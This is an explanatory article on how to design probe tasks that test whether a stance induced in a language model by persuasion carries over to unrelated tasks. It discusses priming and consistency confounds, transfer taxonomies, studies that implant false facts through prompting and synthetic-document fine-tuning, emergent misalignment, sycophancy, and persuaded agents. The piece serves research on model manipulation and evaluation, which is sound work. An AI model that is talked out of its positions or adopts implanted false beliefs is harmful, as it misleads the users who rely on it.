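# Choosing unrelated probe tasks to test whether a language model's induced stance carries over

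## What does a probe task measure after a model has been persuaded?

A large language model produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a given text continues. In a chat, that text is the whole conversation so far, called the model's context. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. A conversation therefore affects the model's later answers only through the context.

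Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that the stated position of OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted in 54.7% of cases after it discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds. An *induced stance* is a position that a model comes to express because of something earlier in the conversation, and the *persuasion topic* is the subject of the argument that produced it. The term "induced stance" covers only what a model expresses. As Geng and colleagues point out, a model's statements and actions, like a person's, need not match its internal beliefs.

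Suppose a user argues an assistant out of its view on privacy law and then asks for help with something else. The new view may affect only what the assistant says about privacy law, or it may also affect the help it gives. To find out, researchers give the model a *probe task* (or probe), a later question or job that could turn out differently if the stance has effects beyond the persuasion topic. Establishing the cause of a difference is much harder than recording it, because the conversation that produced the stance also left a lot of other material in the context.

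### The basic experiment

The experimenter asks the model for its stance, persuades it or holds a neutral conversation with it, asks for its stance again, and then gives it the probe task. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, ran this sequence on agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a web browser. In one of their examples, the agent first chooses between two opposed statements about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. A separate model then writes an argument for the statement the agent did not choose.

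Each run is a fresh conversation. Some runs include this argument, while others contain a *neutral control*, a conversation of matching length and form with no persuasion, such as a request for a chocolate chip cookie recipe in six bullet points. In both groups the agent then goes through the same commitment routine, in which it says whether it agrees with a position, restates the position in its own words and names one consideration it would apply if the topic came up again. The experimenters repeat the stance question and then give the agent the probe, which is either a programming problem or a web research task, such as finding ways to help a friend quit smoking. The probe does not repeat the persuasive text.

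The opening question shows which position the model favours, so that the argument can take the opposite side. Repeating the question after the argument checks whether the model was persuaded. Without that check, an unchanged probe result might only mean that the persuasion failed. The neutral conversation, which is just as long but about something else, gives a baseline for the probe. However, each time the model states its position, the statement stays in the context and can bias later answers towards that position.

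### How to compute carryover

*Carryover* is the difference in probe results between persuaded runs and control runs, whatever its cause:

$$\text{carryover} = s \times (\text{mean probe score, persuaded runs} - \text{mean probe score, neutral-control runs})$$

The sign *s* is +1 if the stance predicts a higher score on the probe and −1 if it predicts a lower one. Researchers have to fix *s* before they see any results, so they first need to write down a *link*, which explains why someone who held the stance would answer the probe differently, and in which direction.

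Suppose an experimenter persuades a model that individuals rather than governments should be responsible for online privacy, then asks it to rate from 0 to 100 a law that makes cyclists wear helmets. Someone who thinks people should manage their own risks would probably like the law less, so *s* is −1. The average rating is 52 over 100 persuaded runs and 61 over 100 control runs, so carryover is −1 × (52 − 61), or +9 points. If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.5 to 14.5. If the persuaded runs had averaged 70, carryover would have been −9. The experimenter would still need to explain a difference that size, but the stance as they understood it would be a poor explanation.

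Geng and colleagues use a different score, which compares a model's answer with its earlier answer to the same question. They subtract the first rating from the second on a 0–100 scale of agreement, and reverse the sign if the first was above 50, so movement toward the opposite side of the scale counts as positive. A drop from 70 to 45 and a rise from 30 to 55 both score 25. This works for a repeated question, but on a new subject the model's original lean gives no direction, so the carryover formula takes its sign from a link. A before-and-after score alone also cannot separate the effect of an argument from the effect of ten rounds of conversation.

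The formula does not identify what caused the carryover. *Stance transfer* is the part of carryover that comes from the stance, and researchers can claim it only after accounting for other things that could have changed the score.

### Rival explanations of a shift

Researchers usually hope to test whether the model adopted the stance and now answers as someone who held it would. For example, a model that has come to distrust government mandates on privacy would rate a helmet law lower because that law is also a mandate.

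*Priming* would produce a shift even if the model had no stance. It is any effect of recently seen material on a later answer that does not depend on the model having taken up a position. Priming is plausible in a language model because the model works by continuing text, and a page of warm words about a subject makes more warm words likely. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) shows how persistent the influence of earlier text can be on factual questions. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim, and the experiment compared the probability the model gave to the wrong answer with its probability in a clean context. Retractions and similar repairs that left the earlier turns in place restored clean behaviour in only two or three of fourteen pairings of a model with a question set, while deleting those turns restored it in all fourteen.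 Retracting the claim removes any reason to accept it on the user's word, so the earlier text seems to influence the model apart from any reason it supplies. However, in the paper's controls, merely mentioning the wrong answer did not account for the effect.

A model may also answer in a way that looks consistent with what it has already said or done. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested the open-weight model LLaMA-3.1-Instruct by holding the question fixed and varying the model's preceding behaviour. The model tended to repeat that behaviour, more so for refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than for invented facts. This is a problem for persuasion studies because a model that has just given way to one user's argument might give way again on any subject. If the probe's predicted answer is also the accommodating one, carryover will rise even if the stance has no effect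 on the answer.

Finally, any long conversation might have changed the probe result in the same way. Jeong and colleagues note that models are sensitive to the length of the context and to how recently material appeared in it, and that this sensitivity is hard to separate from belief. The neutral control is there to subtract this effect. Shnaidman's controls ruled out the length of the dialogue as the reason the wrong answer kept influencing the model. But a multiple-choice question is much more constrained than an hour of web research, so a study with a looser probe needs its own control.

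### Why a probe on the persuasion topic cannot decide between them

The simplest probe is another question about the persuasion topic. A dispute over an experiment in *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this probe. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin on four seven-point questions. They presented the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay, but the ratings still followed it. After a favourable essay, ratings were 2.2 standard deviations above the control group's, a far larger effect than such experiments usually produce in people.

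Lehr and colleagues recognized that their result fits two explanations equally well. One is the human tendency to bring attitudes into line with behaviour, and the other is what they call a context window effect, in which favourable text leads to more favourable text. So they ran a second study that varied whether the model was given the illusion of choosing which essay to write. This illusion increased the effect of the favourable essay from 2.0 to 2.7 standard deviations and that of the hostile essay from 1.4 to 1.8. They argue that a pure context effect should not depend on choice. But most of the shift occurred even without the illusion of choice, and they grant that context effects may account for some of it.

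Cummins and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that an essay's tone shifts GPT-4o's ratings no matter who wrote it. A model has no need to be consistent with someone else's essay, so they argued that the shift doesn't require anything like a self. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al.*, rejected this explanation and presented new data against it.

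Ratings of Putin cannot show whether an induced stance, priming or consistency is responsible, because all three predict higher ratings after praise of Putin. A neutral control removes the effect of length but does not separate these three explanations. The choice manipulation helped somewhat to separate them, but only because it changed the conversation before the probe.

Repeating the original question without the persuasion context does not help establish whether a model's belief has changed either. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes a procedure that does this separately and treats a changed answer as genuine belief change. What a changed answer means depends largely on what is left in the context. If the conversation is still there, its words can prime the answer. If all of it is gone and the model's weights are unchanged, no induced stance can remain, so a different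 answer must have some other source, such as randomness in how the model picks words.

A probe on another subject changes what each explanation predicts. Priming should have less effect, because the persuasive text shares fewer words with the new question. It can still have some, since models are prone to semantic leakage, in which words from a prompt turn up in answers where they are irrelevant. An induced stance should still affect the answer, provided the new subject is linked to it. Consistency is the hardest rival explanation to rule out just by choosing a more distant subject. A model that is only staying consistent with its earlier statement could work out what that statement implies about cycle helmets and answer accordingly.

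### Near and far transfer

Psychologists of learning have argued for more than a century about whether something learned in one setting helps in another. They call it near transfer when the two settings are very similar and far transfer when they differ a great deal. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, treats the two as ends of a continuum. For example, applying plant biochemistry to biodiversity is fairly near, and applying it to climate policy is farther. Similarly, a *near probe* overlaps with the persuasion topic in subject or wording, and a *far probe* is on a different subject but still linked to the stance.

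The review also breaks transfer into steps. A student has to recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it and apply it, and can fail at any of these. Something similar may hold for a model. If a stance doesn't carry over to a far probe, it could be shallow, or it could only be that nothing in the probe prompted the model to use it.

It is not obvious which transfers count as far. The review compares an experiment in which students applied knowledge of bat wings to aircraft design with one in which students failed to transfer knowledge between two ideas from the same section of a textbook chapter. It classes the transfer from bats to aircraft as nearer. That is defensible, since both kinds of wings share a principle, but the review classified the transfers after the results were known, and many readers would have guessed the reverse.

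Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this kind of confusion for the field's lack of progress. Researchers had compared "apples and oranges" because they used one word for many kinds of distance. Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three concern content (what transfers): the learned skill and how specific or general it is, the performance change that counts as evidence, and the memory demands of the new task. Six concern context: knowledge domain, physical context, temporal context, functional context, social context and modality.

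A case can be near on some of these dimensions and far on others. *Transfer* gives the example of a student who takes introductory genetics and, over the winter break, talks with an expectant relative about the chance that the baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge domain is nearly the same, little time has passed, and one person is still dealing with another. But the place has changed from classroom to family gathering, the purpose from coursework to real life, and the modality from exam questions to conversation.

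Barnett and Ceci therefore called it misguided to estimate one effect size for far transfer. Even if each of the nine dimensions had only a near and a far setting, there would be 512 (2⁹) combinations, and an average over the ones researchers happened to study would not describe any one of them. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* still reports little agreement on when skills generalise, partly because researchers mean different things by "context".

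### The dimensions in a conversation with a model

Five of the six context dimensions have a fairly natural counterpart in a chat. The exception is physical context, unless you count the software around the model.

| Dimension | Counterpart | Nearer the persuasion | Farther from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Subject | Another privacy law | Cycle helmets |
| Temporal context | Turns elapsed | The next message | After several unrelated exchanges |
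| Functional context | Purpose of the task | Discussing an issue | Repairing a program |
| Social context | Role | Partner in the debate | Critic of the debate |
| Modality | Form of answer | A rating | A choice of tool |

The number of turns elapsed is the loosest of these matches, because people forget as time passes, whereas a model still has access to every word in its context. Jeong and colleagues put eight unrelated questions and answers between the persuasion and a final stance question. This adds noise and competing material but leaves the persuasion in the context. In Shnaidman's tests, removing turns that contained pressure improved behaviour, but only removing all of them returned it to the clean baseline.

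A probe that recasts the model as a reviewer may weaken the effect it is supposed to detect, even if the subject stays the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity drifted during a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of Indian spiritual traditions. Adding a single exchange, in which the model was told it was under evaluation and criticised its own earlier replies, partly reversed the drift. The paper notes that self-criticism may only have made the model less confident in its next answers, but that too could weaken the effect a probe measures.

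A probe task's purpose and form are easy to confuse with its subject. Geng and colleagues compare supporting veganism with choosing a vegan restaurant, which differ in the form of the answer but hardly in subject. The programming problems of Jeong and colleagues are far from the persuasion in subject, purpose and form. If a model's ratings change but its code does not, the experimenter can't tell which of these three differences was responsible without varying them one at a time.

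## What must "unrelated" mean for a probe to test anything?

A probe on the persuasion topic cannot separate an induced stance from priming, so researchers look for a probe unrelated to that topic. But if the stance has no bearing on the probe, there is no reason to expect the score to rise or to fall. Suppose someone argues a model out of supporting privacy laws, and it then writes a longer Python program than usual. Its new stance on privacy laws gives no reason to expect longer programs, so the extra length shows only that the conversation affected the model in some way. A conversation about football might have had the same effect.

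If the stance bears on the probe, a shift in the expected direction is stronger evidence that the stance carried over. But then the probe is not wholly unrelated, and a critic can say the experimenter has merely asked about the persuasion topic again.

Chance is also harder to rule out without a prediction. The sign *s* in the carryover formula has no value, so the experimenter can report only the size of a difference, and noise alone makes that size greater than zero. In the earlier helmet example, the standard error was 2.8 points, so two groups with no true difference would be about 2.2 points apart on average. A program also has many features to measure. If an experimenter tests ten independent features at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one differs by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Naming one feature and one direction in advance removes most of the freedom to pick out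 a chance result.

### Subject distance and link

"Unrelated" can mean that the probe is on a distant subject, or that the stance gives no reason to answer it differently. The two often go together, but not always. A question about a helmet law has little to do with online privacy, but a stance against privacy mandates still gives a reason to answer it differently. A question about the year the European Union's main privacy law took effect is about online privacy, but its answer doesn't depend on anyone's view of who should protect people's data. Researchers can therefore choose how distant a probe's subject is separately from whether the stance gives a reason to answer it differently.

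| | Link to the stance | No link to the stance |
|---|---|---|
| **Near in subject or wording** | A near probe, such as "Should websites have to ask before they track visitors?" The stance, priming and consistency all predict the same shift. | A near probe that the stance does not touch, such as the year of the privacy law. A shift suggests priming or general disturbance. |
| **Distant in subject** | A far probe, such as a helmet law. A shift in the predicted direction is evidence of stance transfer, although consistency could also produce it. | A no-link probe, such as sorting a list. A shift shows that the conversation disturbed the model. |

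The far probe is the only one for which the stance predicts an answer and priming is weak. The other cells are useful as comparisons. For instance, if persuaded and control runs differ on the year of the privacy law, the conversation has changed the answer in a way the stance can't explain. Some of the carryover on neighbouring questions probably has the same cause.

Both properties come in degrees. Researchers can rate subject distance before the experiment. The strength of a link depends on how many people who held the stance would draw the inference, and how firmly.

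### One stance and five probes

One claim that Jeong and colleagues used in their persuasion experiment reads "Individuals must take responsibility for online privacy without excessive government mandates." The opposing claim is that governments and technology companies must do more. Suppose a model first favors government action and an argument moves it to individual responsibility. The experimenter could then use any of these five probes.

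| Probe | Subject distance | Link | Predicted direction | What a shift would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the same claim in new words | None | The probe restates the stance | More agreement | The persuasion worked on its own topic |
| Rate a law that makes platforms liable for users' posts | Small; still internet regulation | Fairly strong: people should answer for their own conduct, with fewer duties imposed by the state | Less support | Carryover within internet policy, perhaps from priming |
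| Rate a law that requires motorcycle helmets | Large | Moderate: adults should manage their own risks | Less support | Some evidence of stance transfer |
| Split a fire-safety budget between compulsory inspections and voluntary advice | Large, and the answer is an allocation | Weaker: advice leaves the choice to the owner | More money for advice | Some evidence that transfer extends to a choice |
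| Sort a list in Python | Very large | None | None | General disturbance |

The reworded claim provides no evidence about transfer. Platform liability looks like a better test, and Jeong and colleagues treat it as a separate topic from privacy. But technology companies, users and regulation will probably come up in both an argument about privacy mandates and the question about liability.

The liability link is also open to dispute. Some people who dislike mandates like liability because courts compensate victims after the harm, so regulators don't have to write rules beforehand. They would move towards the law after the persuasion. If a model sometimes reasons this way and sometimes the opposite way, the average shift could be close to zero even though the stance affected every answer. The experimenter should write down the reasoning behind the prediction as well as its direction.

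Whether helmets are linked to privacy depends on the argument the model read. The argument that adults can weigh their own risks applies to motorcyclists at least as well as to internet users, but the argument that technology changes too fast for privacy law to keep up hardly applies to helmets, which change slowly. The model would express the same stance on privacy after reading either argument, but only the first supports the prediction.

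The wording of the stance matters too. Almost nobody favours *excessive* mandates, so a model can agree with the claim without changing its view much. It could then still support helmet laws without contradicting itself, so an unchanged rating would not show that a stronger stance fails to transfer.

On the fire-safety budget, someone who wants people to manage their own risks may still want inspectors to visit, because a fire can spread to the neighbours. The expected shift is therefore smaller than for helmets, where most of the danger falls on the rider.

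With the Python task, the risk is that an experimenter invents a link to the stance after seeing the results. If, in persuaded runs, the model wrote its own sorting routine more often than it called Python's built-in one, the experimenter could explain this as self-reliance. If it called the built-in routine more often, the experimenter could explain that as a preference for efficient private solutions over bureaucracy.

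The nearest of these five probes also have the strongest links, so carryover that shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom would fit both stance transfer, which should follow the links, and priming, which should follow the resemblance. To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs some probes that break the pattern, such as a near one with no link.

### Linked but distant probes for implanted facts

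The most fully developed probes of this type come from research on false facts deliberately put into models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that repeats such a fact also believes it in any deeper sense. Of the 24 facts they used, nine were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and five were subtler technical falsehoods. The other ten concerned recent events, half of them from after the model's training data ended. For each fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true.

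They tried three ways of implanting the facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) designed to convince, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- Mechanistic editing changes the part of the model's weights that appears to store a particular fact.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model further on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers used 40,000 such documents for each fact.

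Prompting is the closest of these to persuasion in a chat, since it leaves the weights alone.

Three kinds of probe then tested whether the fact spread. For example, the fact might be the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). In a *downstream task*, the model might write code for a smart oven. A *causal implication* question is about a consequence of the fact, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures, but doesn't mention the fact itself. In a *Fermi estimate*, a rough calculation built from a chain of guesses, the model might estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

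These links are easy to write down because they are chains of cause and effect. Some link closer subjects than others. A bakery's maintenance budget is still about bakeries, but the false law of gravity also affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

Beliefs instilled by prompting or fine-tuning carried over to all three kinds of probe, although prompting worked less well for blatantly false facts. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. A model can therefore apply something it has only read in its context to a question several steps away. Without this ability, a far probe would be useless for persuasion research.

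Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Even the unedited model often gave answers that fitted the false version when the events happened after its training data ended. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to their choice of surprising true events, which made the false versions more plausible. An answer that agrees with an implanted fact is therefore weak evidence without a control.

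Some probes also hinted at the answer. One of the facts was that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. A downstream task on this fact asked the model to repair a trading program, and mentioned that traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The judge's instructions were to discount anything a model could infer from the task itself. Experimenters who study stances could use the same rule or remove such hints.

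Even a specific reference to the fact may not mean that it affected the answer. One Fermi question on the same topic was about the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. In the published example, the invented Fibonacci effect appeared in the prompted model's answer as a reason for growing interest in such programmes, and the estimate was $23 million. The mechanistically edited model's estimate was $23.4 million, with no mention of the effect, and the fine-tuned model's was $66 million. These are single answers, and rough estimates vary a lot, but a judge who looks for signs of the fact could count the prompted answer as a success even if the fact only added a sentence. With a stance, too, it is safer to score the rating or the allocation than to look for references to the argument.

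Slocum and colleagues also tested questions that share words with a fact but have no link to it. One of their facts was that a committee advising the US drug regulator had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. They asked a fine-tuned model for help making committee votes emotionally moving in a novel about a drug salesperson, and it put Relyvrio's trial results into the story, although the vote has no bearing on how to write fiction. The training had made the drug more likely to come up. The researchers reduced such intrusions by mixing ordinary web text into the training and marking the invented documents with a prefix.

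### Why spread does not prove belief

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The fine-tuned beliefs mostly survived, while the prompted ones largely collapsed. For example, one implanted fact was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, the prompted model correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment.

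So a model can use a claim in distant tasks and drop it when asked whether it is true. Pretence can have the same effect. When the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a false claim was true, its answers agreed with the claim on a range of tests, but much less often when a wrong answer would have caused real harm.

Models that play a character also show a gap between using a claim and defending it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They tested the models on claims that each figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. The models reasoned from these claims in 34.5% of cases but stood by them in only 14.2% when told that many experts disagreed. Since they stood by true claims from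 the same period in only 64.9% of cases, it is fairer to compare the 14.2% with 64.9% than with 100%.

Another sign of shallow adoption is that the model names its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when Qwen3-8B, a small model, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. They then trained it on documents about thousands of other false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about, so that the model would treat any new fact in that position as something it knew. The trained model came close to models fine-tuned on the particular fact when tested on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except for events after the end of the training data, but it was still easier to talk out of the fact than they were.

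In a persuasion study, the equivalent would be a model that opposes a helmet law "since we agreed that people should manage their own risks". Such an answer makes consistency with the earlier conversation the more likely explanation. The absence of such answers is weaker evidence against that explanation. Sutradhar and Roger made naming sources even less common by training directly against it, and they warn that this makes their measure harder to trust.

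A model that drops its stance when challenged may still have believed it. The challenge is a new argument, and a person can sincerely hold a view overnight, then give it up after hearing a good reply. A stance can also matter without surviving a challenge. If a persuaded assistant gives different safety advice for the rest of a conversation, the user receives that advice whether or not the assistant would have retracted it under questioning. A far probe can establish that a stance has effects elsewhere, but claiming that the model believes it also requires evidence from a challenge.

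A stance should transfer more weakly and less regularly than a fact, even in a model that has fully adopted the stance. A reasonable person who accepts that cakes bake at 450°F must also accept that ovens run hotter, but can oppose privacy mandates while supporting helmet laws. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated factual beliefs rather than normative ones, which concern what people ought to do.

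### Is a linked probe just a near probe in disguise?

The critic objects that a stance on privacy can bear on helmet laws only if both are about something more general, such as government mandates. In that case, the experimenter has persuaded the model about mandates and then tested it on the same subject.

This is partly right, because a far probe must share a principle with the persuasion for anything to transfer. But the rival explanations depend on other kinds of overlap. Priming works through shared words, subject and format, which an experimenter can change while keeping the principle. An argument about passwords and tracking settings has few words in common with a question about motorcyclists. If the rating still moves as predicted, the model has probably connected the two cases through the principle they share.

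The complaint is much stronger if the persuader states the general principle. If a model reads that governments should never protect adults from their own choices and then opposes a helmet law, it has only applied a sentence in its context to an obvious example. So the persuader should argue only about online privacy and not state the principle.

The experimenter can also add a question on the same subject whose answer the privacy stance should not affect. Alongside the helmet law, the model could rate from 0 to 100 how popular full-face helmets are compared with open-face ones. If the argument has just made the model give lower ratings in general, or has changed how it treats anything to do with motorcycles, both ratings should fall.

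Suppose that support for the law falls by 9 points, as in the earlier example, and the popularity rating falls by 2. The part that depends on the link is then 7 points, but subtracting one difference from the other increases the uncertainty. If separate runs answer each question and each difference has a standard error of 2.8, the result has a standard error of about 4.0 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 14.8. The 7 points are therefore not clearly different from zero, although the original 9-point shift was. Doubling the number of runs would bring the standard error back to 2.8, which is a reasonable way to answer the critic.

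### Could persuasion change general traits?

A shift on a no-link probe might reflect something more interesting than disturbance. Perhaps losing an argument about privacy makes a model more likely to give way to anyone on any topic. This would show up in tasks that have nothing to do with privacy, and a study that used only linked probes could miss it.

The idea is plausible because models tend to repeat what they have just done in a conversation, and training can have effects beyond its subject. Fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, can lead it to give harmful or hostile answers on other subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this with 24 open-ended questions, each asked 50 times. None of the original models' answers were misaligned. After fine-tuning, between 6% and 12.6% were, depending on the model.

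This shows that a narrow cause can have broad effects, but the cause was a change to the weights, whereas a persuasive argument changes only the context. The study is more useful here as an example of how to test for a trait. Sturgeon and colleagues examined the models' internal activity for signs that they treated false statements as true. The change in these signs was largest for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities and close to zero for neutral ones. Using the same number of examples to train a model to play a character had a smaller effect, so the amount of training does not explain the result.

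They also checked whether the misaligned models had merely become stubborn, in which case they should defend everything they say. The misaligned version of Llama stood by misaligned false statements 56% of the time but by true ones only 35% of the time, so general stubbornness could not explain the result.

Pliability needs a similar test, with its own prediction. Before the experiment, the researcher might predict that persuaded models will more often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. The Python task could then serve as a probe. The model writes a correct sorting function, the user insists that it is wrong, and the researcher counts how often the model replaces it with a broken one. This probe still has no link to the privacy stance, but it has a definite link to pliability, so *s* is +1.

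Varying the direction of persuasion can help separate the two explanations. The user could argue for individual responsibility in some runs and for stronger government action in others. If the stance transfers, support for helmet laws should fall in the first group and rise in the second. If the model has become more pliable, it should abandon its sorting function more often in both. As a further control, the user could talk the model out of something trivial, such as the format of a recipe. If giving way makes a model pliable, that concession should have a similar effect.

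Without a prediction of this kind, a shift on a no-link probe is hard to interpret. Jeong and colleagues found that an agent's coding and web research changed after a persuasive argument, but web activity rose whether or not the agent had been persuaded, so the stance may not have caused the change.

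## What happened when persuaded agents were given tasks with no link to the topic?

In *Understanding Persuasion in Long-Running Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent on one subject changes how it works on an unrelated task, an effect they call *persuasion propagation*. The main unrelated tasks were programming problems and web research. A view on university tenure, for example, gives an agent no reason to run more or fewer web searches. The paper is a version of their *Persuasion Propagation* and follows the same steps.

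### The arguments, the tasks and the three arms

The experimenters used five pairs of opposed claims about whether social media platforms should be liable for users' posts, whether university tenure should stay as it is, who is responsible for online privacy, whether to research geoengineering, and whether to limit the risks taken by the first Mars colonists.

The argument was a single sentence of at most 28 words. The model that wrote it used one of five tactics: logic, authority, evidence, urgency, or anchoring, which means opening with a demanding proposal so that a milder one looks reasonable.

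Each run belonged to one of three arms:

- In C0, the agent received the task with no added conversation.
- In C1, it first had a neutral conversation.
- In C2, it first read the persuasive argument.

C1 and C2 included the commitment routine, but C0 did not. Comparing C2 with C0 therefore measures the effect of any earlier conversation as well as the effect of persuasion. Comparing C2 with C1 should remove the effect of the earlier conversation.

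The agent then worked on one of five hard programming problems, revising its code until it passed the tests, or researched one of five topics on the web. The web research instructions required it to open pages on at least five websites. Agents visited about two and a half on average, so the number of websites partly measures how well they followed instructions.

### Did the arguments change the stances?

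The eight unrelated questions were part of a separate opinion-change task, which involved no coding or browsing and tested only whether a new stance lasted. The table shows how often an agent switched sides and still held the new position after the questions.

| Model | No tactic | Range across the five tactics |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 51.5% | 63.3–69.4% |
| mistral-nemo-12b | 32.7% | 41.8–45.9% |
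| llama-3.1-8b | 86.7% | 65.8–80.6% |

Many stances changed with no tactic. gpt-4.1-nano changed its answer at least once in about 80% of the no-tactic runs, including the 28.6% of runs in which it switched and then switched back. Choosing at random between two claims would change the second answer only half the time. Something in the procedure probably pushed the model towards the other claim, and a request to commit to a claim might do this even without an argument.

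The appeal to authority was the most effective tactic on gpt-4.1-nano, with a lasting switch rate of 69%. If the no-tactic rate shows what would have happened anyway, the appeal accounts for about 18 of those 69 percentage points. On llama-3.1-8b, every tactic made a lasting switch less common than it was with no tactic.

With no tactic, gpt-4.1-nano's lasting switches were also more common when more unrelated questions came before the final check. About 28% of runs ended with a lasting switch after one such question, and about 52% after eight. If unrelated material weakens an induced stance, the figure should have fallen. Counting a run as "persuaded" therefore means only that the answer changed, and the argument may often have had little to do with it.

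### The choice of control changes the result

The next table gives the average web research results in each arm and the difference between persuasion and each of the two baselines, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | C0: no added conversation | C1: neutral | C2: persuasion | C2 − C1 | C2 − C0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 83.1 | 66.3 | 95.9 | +29.5 (18.6 to 40.4) | +12.7 (2.7 to 22.8) |
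| Searches | 2.51 | 3.36 | 3.13 | −0.23 (−1.06 to 0.61) | +0.63 (0.05 to 1.21) |
| Websites visited | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.42 | +0.27 (0.06 to 0.49) | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.11) |
| Pages visited | 4.62 | 5.00 | 5.24 | +0.24 (−0.59 to 1.08) | +0.62 (0.11 to 1.14) |

The intervals are approximate. They are based on assumed counts of 150 runs in C0, 150 in C1 and 750 in C2, the numbers that fit the published p-values. They are also calculated as if every run were independent, but all the runs share five research topics, so the true uncertainty is larger.

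Agents in the persuasion arm took 45% longer and visited 13% more websites than agents given a neutral conversation (C1). Compared with agents given no added conversation (C0), they took 15% longer and visited 2% fewer websites. They ran 7% fewer searches than the C1 agents but 25% more than the C0 agents. Only the comparison with C1 therefore suggests that persuasion made agents consult more sources.

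Most of this disagreement comes from the neutral conversation, which shortened web research by 16.8 seconds. The persuasive conversation lengthened it by 12.7 seconds, so the neutral one accounts for more than half of the 29.5-second gap between them.

The coding result reverses even more sharply when the baseline changes. Another version of the paper reports that, compared with the neutral control, persuaded agents spent 56% longer on web research, visited 16.3% more websites and finished coding 51% faster. Compared with agents given no added conversation, they were about 18% slower at coding. Both coding figures can be right only if the neutral conversation slowed coding a great deal.

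The main claim also differs between versions. *Understanding Persuasion in Long-Running Agents* calls the effects of persuasion through conversation "weak and inconsistent" and leads with a different experiment, in which the experimenters simply told each agent what it believed. This is a more cautious claim about persuasion than a 56% increase, and the comparison between baselines supports that caution.

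Task length can also reverse the result. Jeong and colleagues joined three research tasks into one long run and again compared each arm with C0. The neutral conversation now added 43.5 seconds, while the persuasive one added 24.0 seconds when the agent changed its stance and 26.8 when it did not. So persuaded agents were slower than the neutral control on single tasks but faster than the control on long ones. An agent's view about tenure or Mars seems unlikely to explain both results.

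### Is a neutral conversation neutral?

C1 can be defended as the better control because it matches the persuasive conversation in length and position, while C0 matches neither. This is a good reason not to rely on C0 alone, since earlier conversation can affect later work even when it contains no persuasion. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 task switches within a conversation and found that many significantly reduced performance on the second task.

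They measured this against a model with no conversation history. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, instead compared two histories, one with examples of the task being tested and one with examples of a different task. They argue that a baseline with no history mixes up the effect of switching tasks with the effects of a longer context and of having any examples. Jeong and colleagues' neutral arm follows similar reasoning.

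However, the same experiments show that one history is a poor substitute for another. When three multiple-choice mathematics questions came before a question about an image, GPT-4.1-mini scored 62.6% lower than it did after three examples of the image task. When the tasks were swapped, the drop was only 4.8%. Part of each drop may come from losing helpful examples, but the gap between the two shows how much the history's content matters. A change in the form of the answer also lowered this model's score by about six percentage points with three examples in the history.

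The neutral conversation, a request for a cookie recipe in six bullet points, might itself affect what the agent does next by encouraging short, list-like work, which a discussion of tenure doesn't do. A study could check this by using several neutral conversations, such as a recipe, a summary of a football match and an explanation of tides. If results differ as much among these conversations as they do between the persuasion and recipe arms, the difference between those two arms is weak evidence that persuasion had an effect.

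The commitment routine also complicates the control because it includes a question about a target stance in C1 as well as in C2, and that question alone might change some agents' positions. Subtracting C1 would then remove some of the stance's effect along with the conversation's effect.

An agent's own messages during a conversation can also affect its later answers. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

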